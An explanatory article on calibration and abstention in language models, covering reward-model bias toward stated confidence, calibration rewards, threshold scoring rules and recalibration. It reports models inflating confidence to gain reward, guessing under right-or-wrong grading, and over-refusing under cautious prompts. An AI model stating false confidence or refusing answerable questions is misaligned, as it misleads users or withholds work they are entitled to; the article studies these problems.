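One cause of overconfidence is the reward model that scores an assistant's replies during post-training. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether stating a confidence score changes the reward. They took pairs of replies, one better and one worse, and added a random confidence score from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10 to the end of each reply. When they compared two copies of the same reply, the reward models they tested consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even if the reply was the worse one of its pair. An assistant trained with such a reward model can get a higher reward by stating high confidence, whatever its answer.

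On a set of everyday knowledge questions, two assistants mostly gave confidence scores at the top of the scale, while their earlier versions, from before this stage of training, gave a wide range of scores.

To counter the bias, Leng and colleagues changed how the reward is calculated. They removed the confidence score from the reply, had the reward model score what was left, and then adjusted the result:

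reward = r + 2 × (r − r̄) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score for the reply alone, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. Stating 90% adds 0.8 to the reward if the reply scores one point above the average and subtracts 0.8 if it scores one point below, so a low figure gives a higher reward in the second case.

With this change, a small Llama model's calibration error on the everyday knowledge questions was 0.046, compared with 0.173 after ordinary training. AUROC was 0.58 in both cases. The model's stated confidence was therefore less exaggerated on average, but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

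The bias in reward models cannot be the only cause of the overconfidence. When the Llama model answered directly, ordinary training lowered its calibration error on four of the six question sets, because accuracy rose more than confidence did. The model was also badly overconfident before that training. On TruthfulQA, its calibration error was 0.461 before and 0.425 after.

### Separate signals inside the model

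Models can contain information about their own accuracy that hardly affects the confidence they state. Miao and Ungar found this by using two separate prompts. One asked only for an answer, and the researchers sampled 50 answers per question to measure how often the model was right. The other asked only how confident the model was that it could answer correctly. They then looked for the direction in the model's internal activity that best tracked each quantity. (A model's activity at any moment is a list of numbers that defines a point in space, and a direction is a way of moving that point.) The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

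The confidence direction influences the stated figure. When Miao and Ungar pushed Llama 3.1 8B's activity along it, average confidence on trivia questions rose from 48% to 88%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 18%. They then built a system that reads the accuracy signal and adjusts the stated confidence to match. This cut calibration errors to between a quarter and a seventh of their former size, but it requires access to the model's internals.

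A third prompt asked for an answer and a confidence figure together. Miao and Ungar calculated the directions for accuracy and confidence slightly differently for this prompt, and found that they pointed against each other, with a cosine as low as −0.63. They conclude that solving a problem interferes with rating it. But they took their readings at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so they could not measure how working through a question affects the confidence figure. Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that working through a question usually helps.

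### What the figure predicts

Stated confidence may reflect something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in two stages. First, a model answered a question and, in a separate step, rated its confidence. Nothing in the prompts mentioned what would follow. The model then saw its answer again and had to decide whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well the confidence rating predicted each outcome:

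gap = AUROC for whether the model kept its answer − AUROC for whether the answer was right

If confidence is mainly an estimate of correctness, the gap should be small. It averaged 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format, but the average for token probabilities was close to zero. The gap was also positive in 15 of 16 tests of reasoning models. In the four models without reasoning, which included GPT-4o, confidence phrases separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities.

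Such a gap could arise even if a model's ratings were genuine estimates of correctness. If the model withheld every answer it rated below 60%, its ratings would predict its decisions perfectly but correctness less well, because some answers rated at 90% would be wrong.

To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain, because those probabilities were the best predictor of correctness in these models. The remainder still predicted the decision in all eight tests of the models without reasoning (median AUROC 0.64), which noise alone should not do. It predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49).

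Measurements of Gemma 4 31B's internal activity fit this result. Just after the model answered, and before it was told that it would have to make a decision, a simple readout of that activity predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.94. The best readout for whether the answer was correct reached about 0.66.

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly expresses how ready a model is to stand by its answer. Mistaken belief could be a less striking explanation for the part of confidence that predicts whether the model keeps its answer but not whether the answer is correct. A firm false belief would lead the model both to rate its wrong answer highly and to keep it. Either way, a high figure is better evidence that the model will repeat its answer than that the answer is true.

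*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested four models. In all four, stated confidence was worse than calibrated token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it improved predictions of when the model would decline to answer.

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which had models judge other texts, found that stated confidence agreed better with the models' judgments in GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro than in their predecessors. A model can become more consistent in this way without becoming better at recognising its mistakes.

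### Rewarding honest figures

A user can prompt a model for an honest confidence figure, but training can reward the model for giving one. The usual reinforcement learning for reasoning models ignores stated confidence. It gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. With y as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c as the stated confidence:

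reward = y − (c − y)²

A right answer at 95% earns 0.9975, and a wrong one at 95% earns −0.9025. A wrong answer at 10% costs only 0.01.

The best strategy follows from the average reward. If an answer has a true chance p of being right, then the average of y is p, and the average Brier penalty works out as p(1 − p) + (c − p)². Subtracting the penalty from p leaves:

average reward = p² − (c − p)²

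As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by stating the true probability, which makes the second term zero. The remaining term, p², is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also does best by giving its most probable answer. If that answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% scores 0.09 on average, while stating 95% scores −0.33.

Rewarding calibration alone would not work, because a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. RLCR also rewards correctness, so a model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.09 on average for an honest attempt, compared with 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. A logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it has no upper limit and can outweigh the reward for a right answer. With that penalty, the same honest attempt would score about −0.31 on average, so the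 deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. To separate the effect of training from that of the prompt, they also asked the models to analyse their uncertainty before giving a figure, and then left out that step:

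| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, prompted to analyse uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLCR, without the analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR, with the analysis | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the prompt alone lowered the ordinary model's error by 0.03, while the new reward lowered it by 0.28, even without the analysis. RLCR also made the stated figures better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The ordinary model's AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance. With RLCR, it was 0.69, and it was almost as high on the six other sets.

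RLCR's error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. A separate model trained only to judge the answers came close to RLCR, with errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, and it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones on maths (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). However, that approach requires running a second model. Neither method is available to someone who can only send prompts to a commercial assistant.

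### Why the starting range matters

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three small reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies before reinforcement learning. Because this training can only reward what a model writes, a model that almost never writes "30%" has few chances to learn when 30% would be right.

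They show this in a simplified model of training, in which the model picks one confidence value from a fixed list. If πᵢ is the probability of picking value i, uᵢ is the average reward for that value, and J is the average reward over all values, then:

push towards value i = πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

The push towards a confidence figure is proportional to how often the model already uses it. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model can write only 95% or 30%. The average Brier penalty is 0.63 for writing 95% and 0.21 for writing 30%, so 30% is much better. If the model writes 30% half the time, the push towards it is 0.106. If it writes 30% only once in a hundred replies, the push is 0.004, about 25 times weaker.

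The hard-easy effect may persist even after a model is trained for calibration. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and compared its results on two sets of maths problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is an extra stage of training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target:

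target = 0.5 × share of the 50 answers that were right + 0.5 × (1 if this answer was right, 0 if it was wrong)

If the model gets a question right in 20 of 50 attempts, the target is 70% for its right answers and 20% for its wrong ones. Averaged over the 50 answers, the targets come to 40%, the model's success rate on that question. The researchers then select equal numbers of examples for each target value, because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0% or 100%. The model learns confidence figures from all the examples but reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't learn to repeat its mistakes.

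The table shows how the extra stage changed the results of RLCR on eight sets of maths problems and eight sets of other questions, many of them factual:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT also lowered the calibration error and raised AUROC with each of the four other reinforcement learning methods the researchers tried. But RLCR alone had already brought large gains from the same narrow starting range, so the range limits such training but doesn't prevent it. Most of the further improvement on the other questions was in calibration. AUROC rose by only 0.02 there, so the model's confidence was hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

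Training on examples can fail for a similar reason. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) taught Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. He based the target for each question on how many of ten sampled answers were right. Following his preregistered plan, he kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was correct. That removed nearly all the low targets, and the model learned to write 95% almost every time. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

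When he put the other questions back, AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, so the stated figures now separated good answers from bad ones. They were still far too extreme. The model wrote almost nothing but 5% and 95%, because it had usually got each training question right either every time or never, but 77% of its answers at 95% were right, as were 22% of those at 5%. This second attempt was not part of the plan, and it lowered the model's accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7%.

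## Letting the model decline to answer

A low confidence figure is a warning, but readers can still copy the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time and have a calibration error of zero. They suggest that in many uses it would be better to withhold such answers, particularly from people who ignore warnings. Research papers call it abstention when a model replies "I don't know" instead.

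A prompt has to get the model to decline when it would otherwise make up an answer, without also withholding answers it had right. This is much harder than just permitting "I don't know".

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. An answer with probability p of being right scores p on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing never scores lower on average than declining. Suppose a model has no information about the birthdays of 1,000 people. If it picks dates at random, it will get about three right and outrank a model that answers "I don't know" every time.

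Kalai and colleagues first made this argument in 2025, in the paper with the three invented dissertation titles. For the 2026 version, they examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives credit for admitting uncertainty. On WildBench, "I don't know" may still earn only 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair reply with factual errors earns 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so a version that guesses has an advantage.

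Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | None about guessing | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None about guessing | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | Never decline | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Never decline | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With no instruction, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5 mini, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models have to guess, GPT-5 mini is slightly more accurate. Guessing raised GPT-5 mini's right answers by 5.8 points and its wrong answers by 55.9 points. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers was right, so the model had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

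The argument shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from those scores. GPT-5 mini is evidence that a developer will sometimes release a model that declines often and has lower accuracy as a result.

### The threshold rule

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing questions but stating the scoring rule in the prompt, with a penalty for wrong answers. The rule starts from a confidence threshold t, the chance of being right above which the model should answer. A right answer scores 1, declining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If an answer has a chance p of being right, then:

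average score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The result is positive when p is greater than t and negative when p is smaller. Answering therefore pays only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, the rule gives:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
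| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 | Decline |

A user can also start from the stakes and work out the threshold. If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is L/(1 + L). A made-up expansion of an acronym may do little harm, so a threshold of 0.5 could be enough. A made-up load limit for a lift could do much more harm, so the threshold should be higher.

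In a second form of the same rule, a wrong answer scores 0 and declining earns t points. Kalai and colleagues used this form in their main experiments because it is easier to follow. If declining earns 75% of the credit, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%.

Either form works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. A model that estimates its chance at 95% when the true chance is 80% will answer at a threshold of 0.9 and lose a point per question on average.

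### Small models barely respond to the threshold

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether models follow the rule. It covers 12 checkpoints, saved at three stages of post-training for each of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). The checkpoints answered 1,000 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. The prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below the threshold, and stated how much credit it would get for abstaining.

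At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 checkpoints scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. They may have chosen badly when to decline or just known little, since they got only 35% to 61% of the questions right when they had to answer.

To separate these explanations, Moon varied the threshold on 500 of the questions and added one line to half of the prompts: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the checkpoints declined on average:

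| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line that offered "I abstain" as a reply raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should also have raised abstention, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 without it. The checkpoints abstained more when offered the reply but did not adjust to the threshold stated with it.

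An abstention rate that is already 93% can't rise much, but the threshold made no more difference to larger open models that abstained less often. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, declined 38% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5 and 41% at 0.9.

Some decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should not answer it at 0.9. Without the extra line, the released version of OLMo 3 made this kind of reversal on 40% of the questions. The average over the 12 checkpoints was 13.5%.

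Other changes of wording at the same threshold of 0.75 moved abstention far more than the threshold did:

| Wording | Declined |
|---|---|
| Rule plus "Keep your reply to a few words." | 9% |
| "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure", otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Original rule | 20% |
| Points: 1 for right, −3 for wrong, 0 for "I don't know" | 24% |
| Points: 1 for right, 0 for wrong, 0.75 for "I don't know" | 35% |
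| No threshold, only permission to say "I don't know" | 55% |

In the top row, a request for brevity halved the rate of abstention, perhaps because asking for a few words resembles asking for a name or a date. The line with "I abstain" also restricts the reply to a short form, but it includes declining among the permitted replies. It therefore makes sense to put the length limit and the option to decline in the same instruction.

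A fixed phrase also makes refusals easier to count. When the prompt lacked the line, more than a third of the replies that the automatic grader counted as abstentions did not openly decline in their first sentence, so searching that sentence for "I don't know" would have missed them.

Moon then removed the need for the models to estimate anything. On 50 questions, the prompt showed the model its own answer, gave the probability that the answer was correct, stated the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. Let D be the fall in the probability of giving the answer when t rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Then:

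responsiveness = average D at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% − average D at 20%, 40% and 95%

If an answer has an 80% chance of being correct, the model should give it at the lower threshold and abstain at the higher one, so D should be 1. If the chance is 95%, the model should answer at both thresholds, so D should be 0. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

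Part of the reason may be that some of them did not rely fully on the probability in the prompt. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the supplied probability. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the supplied probability but still hardly used the threshold. Two larger models did much better on this test (0.46 for Qwen3-14B and 0.31 for Phi-4), but the share of ordinary questions they declined rose by only about three percentage points when the threshold rose. Being able to compare two given numbers was not enough for them to apply the rule to their own answers.

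Training had limited success. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or decline at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.3, which was not used in training, the model answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 0.5. When trained on four thresholds, it did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose. But asking either version to keep its reply to a few words undid the training. At 0.75, this request raised the share of questions answered by the model trained on two thresholds from 1% to more than 92%.

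### Larger models respond, but not by the right amount

Kalai and colleagues tested four large commercial models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. All four declined more often as the stated threshold rose. The last column of the table is calculated from the right and wrong answers they gave when the prompt contained no rule, with the same penalty of 9 applied afterwards:

| Model | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 | Score at t = 0.9 | Score at t = 0.9, rule not stated |
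|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 | −3.5 |
| Grok 4 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 | −3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 | −2.3 |

Stating the rule clearly helped, more than halving three models' losses at the highest penalty. But all four models still scored below zero at 0.75 and 0.9, where declining every question would have scored zero. They answered too often given the penalty for wrong answers, as overconfident models would.

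These scores improved when the model answered each question twice and declined if it judged that the two answers disagreed. At a threshold of 0.5, this check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. It also helped all four models at the higher thresholds. Under ordinary grading, the check would have seemed harmful because it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%.

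GPT-4o, an older model, erred in the other direction. For *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and told the model to decline if its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. They measured its confidence separately, from token probabilities corrected for overconfidence. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, its behaviour fitted this line:

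threshold at which it declines half the time ≈ 1.8 × confidence − 97.6

At 80% confidence, a model that followed the instruction would keep answering until the threshold reached 80%, but GPT-4o already declined half of the questions at a threshold of about 46%. Its slope of 1.8 also means that it weighted its own confidence nearly twice as heavily as the threshold. DeepSeek's slope was close to the ideal of 1, and Gemma 3 27B's was only 0.66.

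Gemma's result depended on rewording the prompt. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of that prompt and used the one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. Larger models can follow a threshold to some degree, but a prompt that works for one may have almost no effect on another.

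### Permission, payoffs and principles

The most common instruction simply permits the model to say "I don't know", and its effect is hard to predict. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this instruction with a longer prompt on PopQA. The longer prompt asked the model to state its confidence, announced scores of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for declining, and listed five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering has a higher expected score than declining when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, so the implied threshold is 70%.

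Whenever a model declined, the researchers then made it guess, so they knew what it had withheld. They also tried a third method, in which they ranked the answers by stated confidence and kept as many of the highest as the longer prompt had let through:

| Model | Method | Coverage | Shown answers that were wrong | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Permission | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% |
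| GPT-5 mini | Longer prompt | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | Ranking by confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Permission | 70.4% | 32.5% | 47.0% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Longer prompt | 70.6% | 32.2% | 50.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Ranking by confidence | 70.6% | 33.0% | 47.6% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Permission | 0.2% | 12.1% | 100% | 0.6% |
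| Llama 3 8B | Longer prompt | 44.7% | 51.5% | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Ranking by confidence | 44.7% | 57.1% | 63.6% | 63.9% |

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answered. Given only permission to decline, Llama 3 8B declined almost every question, and GPT-5 mini declined more than half of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite responded much as it did to the longer prompt.

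To compare methods, Zong and colleagues add the last two columns and subtract 1:

quality of abstention = share of wrong answers withheld + share of right answers shown − 1

A model that declines at random scores 0, whatever its coverage, and a perfect one scores 1. The paper reports that the longer prompt improved this score by 28.7% on average, compared with collecting answers with confidence figures and discarding the doubtful ones afterwards. The improvement was 78% for Llama 3 8B and 16% for Gemini, but the longer prompt was 8% worse for GPT-5 mini.

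Each part of the longer prompt helped. Without the payoffs, GPT-5 mini's coverage rose from 56% to 76%, and the share of its answers that were wrong rose from 36% to 43%. Without the request for confidence, coverage fell to 25%, and the model was worse at declining the questions it would have gotten wrong. Asking for a confidence figure is therefore useful even if nobody reads it.

However, the models did not use the payoffs to calculate whether to answer. The researchers raised the reward for a right answer to 100 in one test and the penalty for a wrong one to 100 in another. A model that maximised its score would answer whenever its chance of being right was above about 1% in the first test, and only when it was above about 99% in the second. GPT-5 mini reacted far more to the reward for declining than to either change. Moon's small models hardly reacted to the size of that reward, and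 Moon suggests that the two findings are consistent if what matters is whether declining earns any reward.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

Because models apply thresholds so loosely, software can do it for them. Moon told the small models never to decline, obtained P(True) for each answer, converted it into a probability with the help of questions whose answers were known, and kept the answer only if the probability exceeded t. Raising the threshold can then only lower coverage. The table compares this with the prompt that names "I abstain":

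| Threshold | Coverage, prompt | Accuracy, prompt | Coverage, outside threshold | Accuracy, outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At 0.5, the outside threshold was clearly better, by 0.13 points per question on the scale with penalties. It gained by answering many more questions that were worth answering. There was no clear sign that it chose better questions, because the two methods were about equally accurate when Moon compared equal numbers of answers. At 0.75, the difference in score was too small to distinguish from zero. At 0.9, the outside threshold was slightly ahead, but grading about three replies per checkpoint differently would have erased the lead.

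These results depended on fitting the conversion to known answers from the same mixture of questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, 29% of the answers passed the outside threshold at 0.75. The method scored about 0.28 points per question less than the "I abstain" prompt, and also less than declining everything. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was cautious and did well at 0.5. This is probably because a given value of P(True) is weaker evidence of a correct answer on obscure subjects, so a conversion fitted on familiar ones gives confidence that is too high. Without any conversion, the method also did worse than declining everything at 0.75.

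An outside threshold therefore reliably controls how many questions get an answer. Checking whether those answers are good enough requires testing the threshold on the kind of questions it will face.

### Two profiles at the frontier

Current models differ greatly in how often they decline. The best public comparison is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions about business, law, health, science, the humanities and software. It reports three measures:

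accuracy = right answers / all questions

net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The net score is the threshold rule with t = 0.5, multiplied by 100. The hallucination rate is the share of questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it did not get right.

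In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the benchmark at its highest setting, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference means that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. It failed to give the right answer to 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate was roughly 12/21, or 57%. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4%.

Of the questions Fable got either right or wrong, it got about 87% right, so its rate of 57% does not mean that most of its answers were wrong. A low rate also does not show that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. Kalai and colleagues likewise consider it a misconception that only larger models can avoid hallucinations.

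Which profile is better depends on the cost of an error. Fable's score per 100 questions is 79 minus 12 times the penalty. For comparison, suppose a cautious model had Argon's rate of 4% but was right on only 60% of the questions. It would give 1.6 wrong answers per 100:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold t | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cautious model (invented example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 67 | 58 |
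| 3 | 0.75 | 43 | 55 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −29 | 46 |

The cautious model scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 1.8 times the credit for a right one. This comparison holds Fable's behaviour fixed, although a prompt that stated the penalty might well make it decline more often.

Fable's profile suits a person who will check the answer anyway, such as a researcher who wants a name to search for or a writer who wants a first draft of a timeline. A guess is useful to them because checking a wrong name takes a minute, while having no name may add an hour to the work. Argon's profile suits answers that nobody will check, such as entries that a program writes straight into a database. It also suits systems that can pass a declined question to a search tool or a human expert, because "I don't know" then leads to an answer.

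### What needless refusals cost

Wrong answers are easier to notice than right answers that the model withheld, so people may make a prompt too cautious. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* includes an example, a prompt that warned GPT-4o that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", even though every question had a correct option.

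| GPT-4o | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose an option | 63.7% | 36.3% | 0% |
| Urged to decline if unsure | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |

The warning reduced wrong answers by 22.9 percentage points and right answers by 33.7. Among the answers GPT-4o still gave, accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. With a penalty of L for each wrong answer, the warning is worthwhile only if 22.9 × L is greater than 33.7, which means a wrong answer must do at least about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer in a quiz or a first search would not do that much harm. A wrong drug dose would, but 69% accuracy is far too low for that use anyway.

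A user who sees only "I don't know" cannot calculate this without the withheld answers, but can estimate it by asking a sample of the declined questions again with an instruction to guess. If most of the guesses are wrong, as they were for GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA, the refusals are justified. If half of them are right, the prompt is too cautious for most purposes.

In an ordinary chat window, where the model has to make the decision itself, a reasonable prompt names the reply for declining, states the stakes and keeps the length limit in the same sentence:

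> Reply with only the answer, in as few words as possible, or with "I don't know". A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and "I don't know" earns 0, so answer only if you are more than 75% likely to be right.

No study here tested this exact wording, and changing the 3 to a 9 may have little effect. If software handles the replies, collecting every answer with its confidence and letting the software decide which to keep usually works better. The basic prompt for a short answer and a percentage can work for this, with an added instruction to answer even when unsure.

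The software then replaces every answer whose stated confidence is below the threshold with "I don't know". Users can change the threshold later without asking the questions again, and they can still check the withheld answers. Stated confidence is usually too high, so answers that pass a 75% threshold will be right less than 75% of the time until someone corrects the figures using results from similar questions.

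## Testing and correcting the figures on your own questions

A few hundred questions with known answers are enough to find out how often a model's 95% answers are right, and to replace the 95% with a better figure. Published results are a poor substitute, because the gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the model, the prompt and the difficulty of the questions. The test has six steps:

1. Collect questions like those the system will meet, with the same mixture of easy, obscure and badly worded ones, and look up the right answers. Put half of them aside.
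2. Fix the model, its settings and the full wording of the prompt.
3. Run the other half and save every reply, including refusals and replies without a readable figure.
4. Grade the answers without looking at the confidence figures.
5. Count the right answers at each stated figure and work out a correction.
6. Apply the correction to the unused half and check that it still works.

Testing the correction on separate questions is necessary because it always looks good on the answers used to fit it. Someone with too few questions to split in half can divide them into five parts, fit the correction on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been used once for testing.

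Suppose the first half contains 200 questions, with these results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 120 | 96 | 80% | ±7 |
| 90% | 45 | 27 | 60% | ±14 |
| 80% | 25 | 14 | 56% | ±19 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | ±30 |

A user should therefore read this model's 95% as 80%, give or take about 7 points. The margin comes from the usual formula for a proportion, where a is the accuracy and n the number of answers:

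margin = 1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) / n)

If the model had written 95% on only 20 answers and been right on 16 of them, accuracy would again be 80%, but the margin would be about 18 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers.

The formula is rough for small groups and fails if every answer is right, because it then gives a margin of zero. In that case, an exact calculation gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the true error rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of answers in the group. For 30 right answers out of 30, that limit is 9.5%.

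A strict limit on errors therefore requires many questions. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) used exact limits of this kind to decide when 11 small open models could answer without a human check. Shen used 200 questions from each of two multiple-choice sets for fitting. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set had a confidence threshold that guaranteed an error rate below 20%, and none had one that guaranteed 10%.

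### Three kinds of correction

The simplest correction is a lookup table that replaces each stated figure with the accuracy of its group. In the example, 95% becomes 80%, 90% becomes 60%, 80% becomes 56%, and 60% stays the same. Answers the model rated at 60% would then rank above those it rated at 80%, on the evidence of ten answers. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) requires at least ten answers per group, which this table barely meets.

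Isotonic regression removes such reversals. It goes through the stated figures from lowest to highest and merges neighbouring groups wherever accuracy falls. Here it merges the 60% and 80% groups, which together have 20 right answers out of 35, and gives both 57%. It can fit any rising pattern, but *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) warns that this flexibility makes it more prone to overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the sample.

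Temperature scaling applies one fitted number, T, to every figure. (It has nothing to do with the temperature setting that controls random sampling.) If c is the stated confidence:

corrected odds = (c / (1 − c))^(1/T)

corrected confidence = corrected odds / (1 + corrected odds)

When T is above 1, every figure moves towards 50%. In the example, a T of about 2.5 fits best. A stated confidence of 95% is odds of 19 to 1, and 19^(1/2.5) is about 3.25, so the corrected confidence is 3.25 / 4.25, or 76%.

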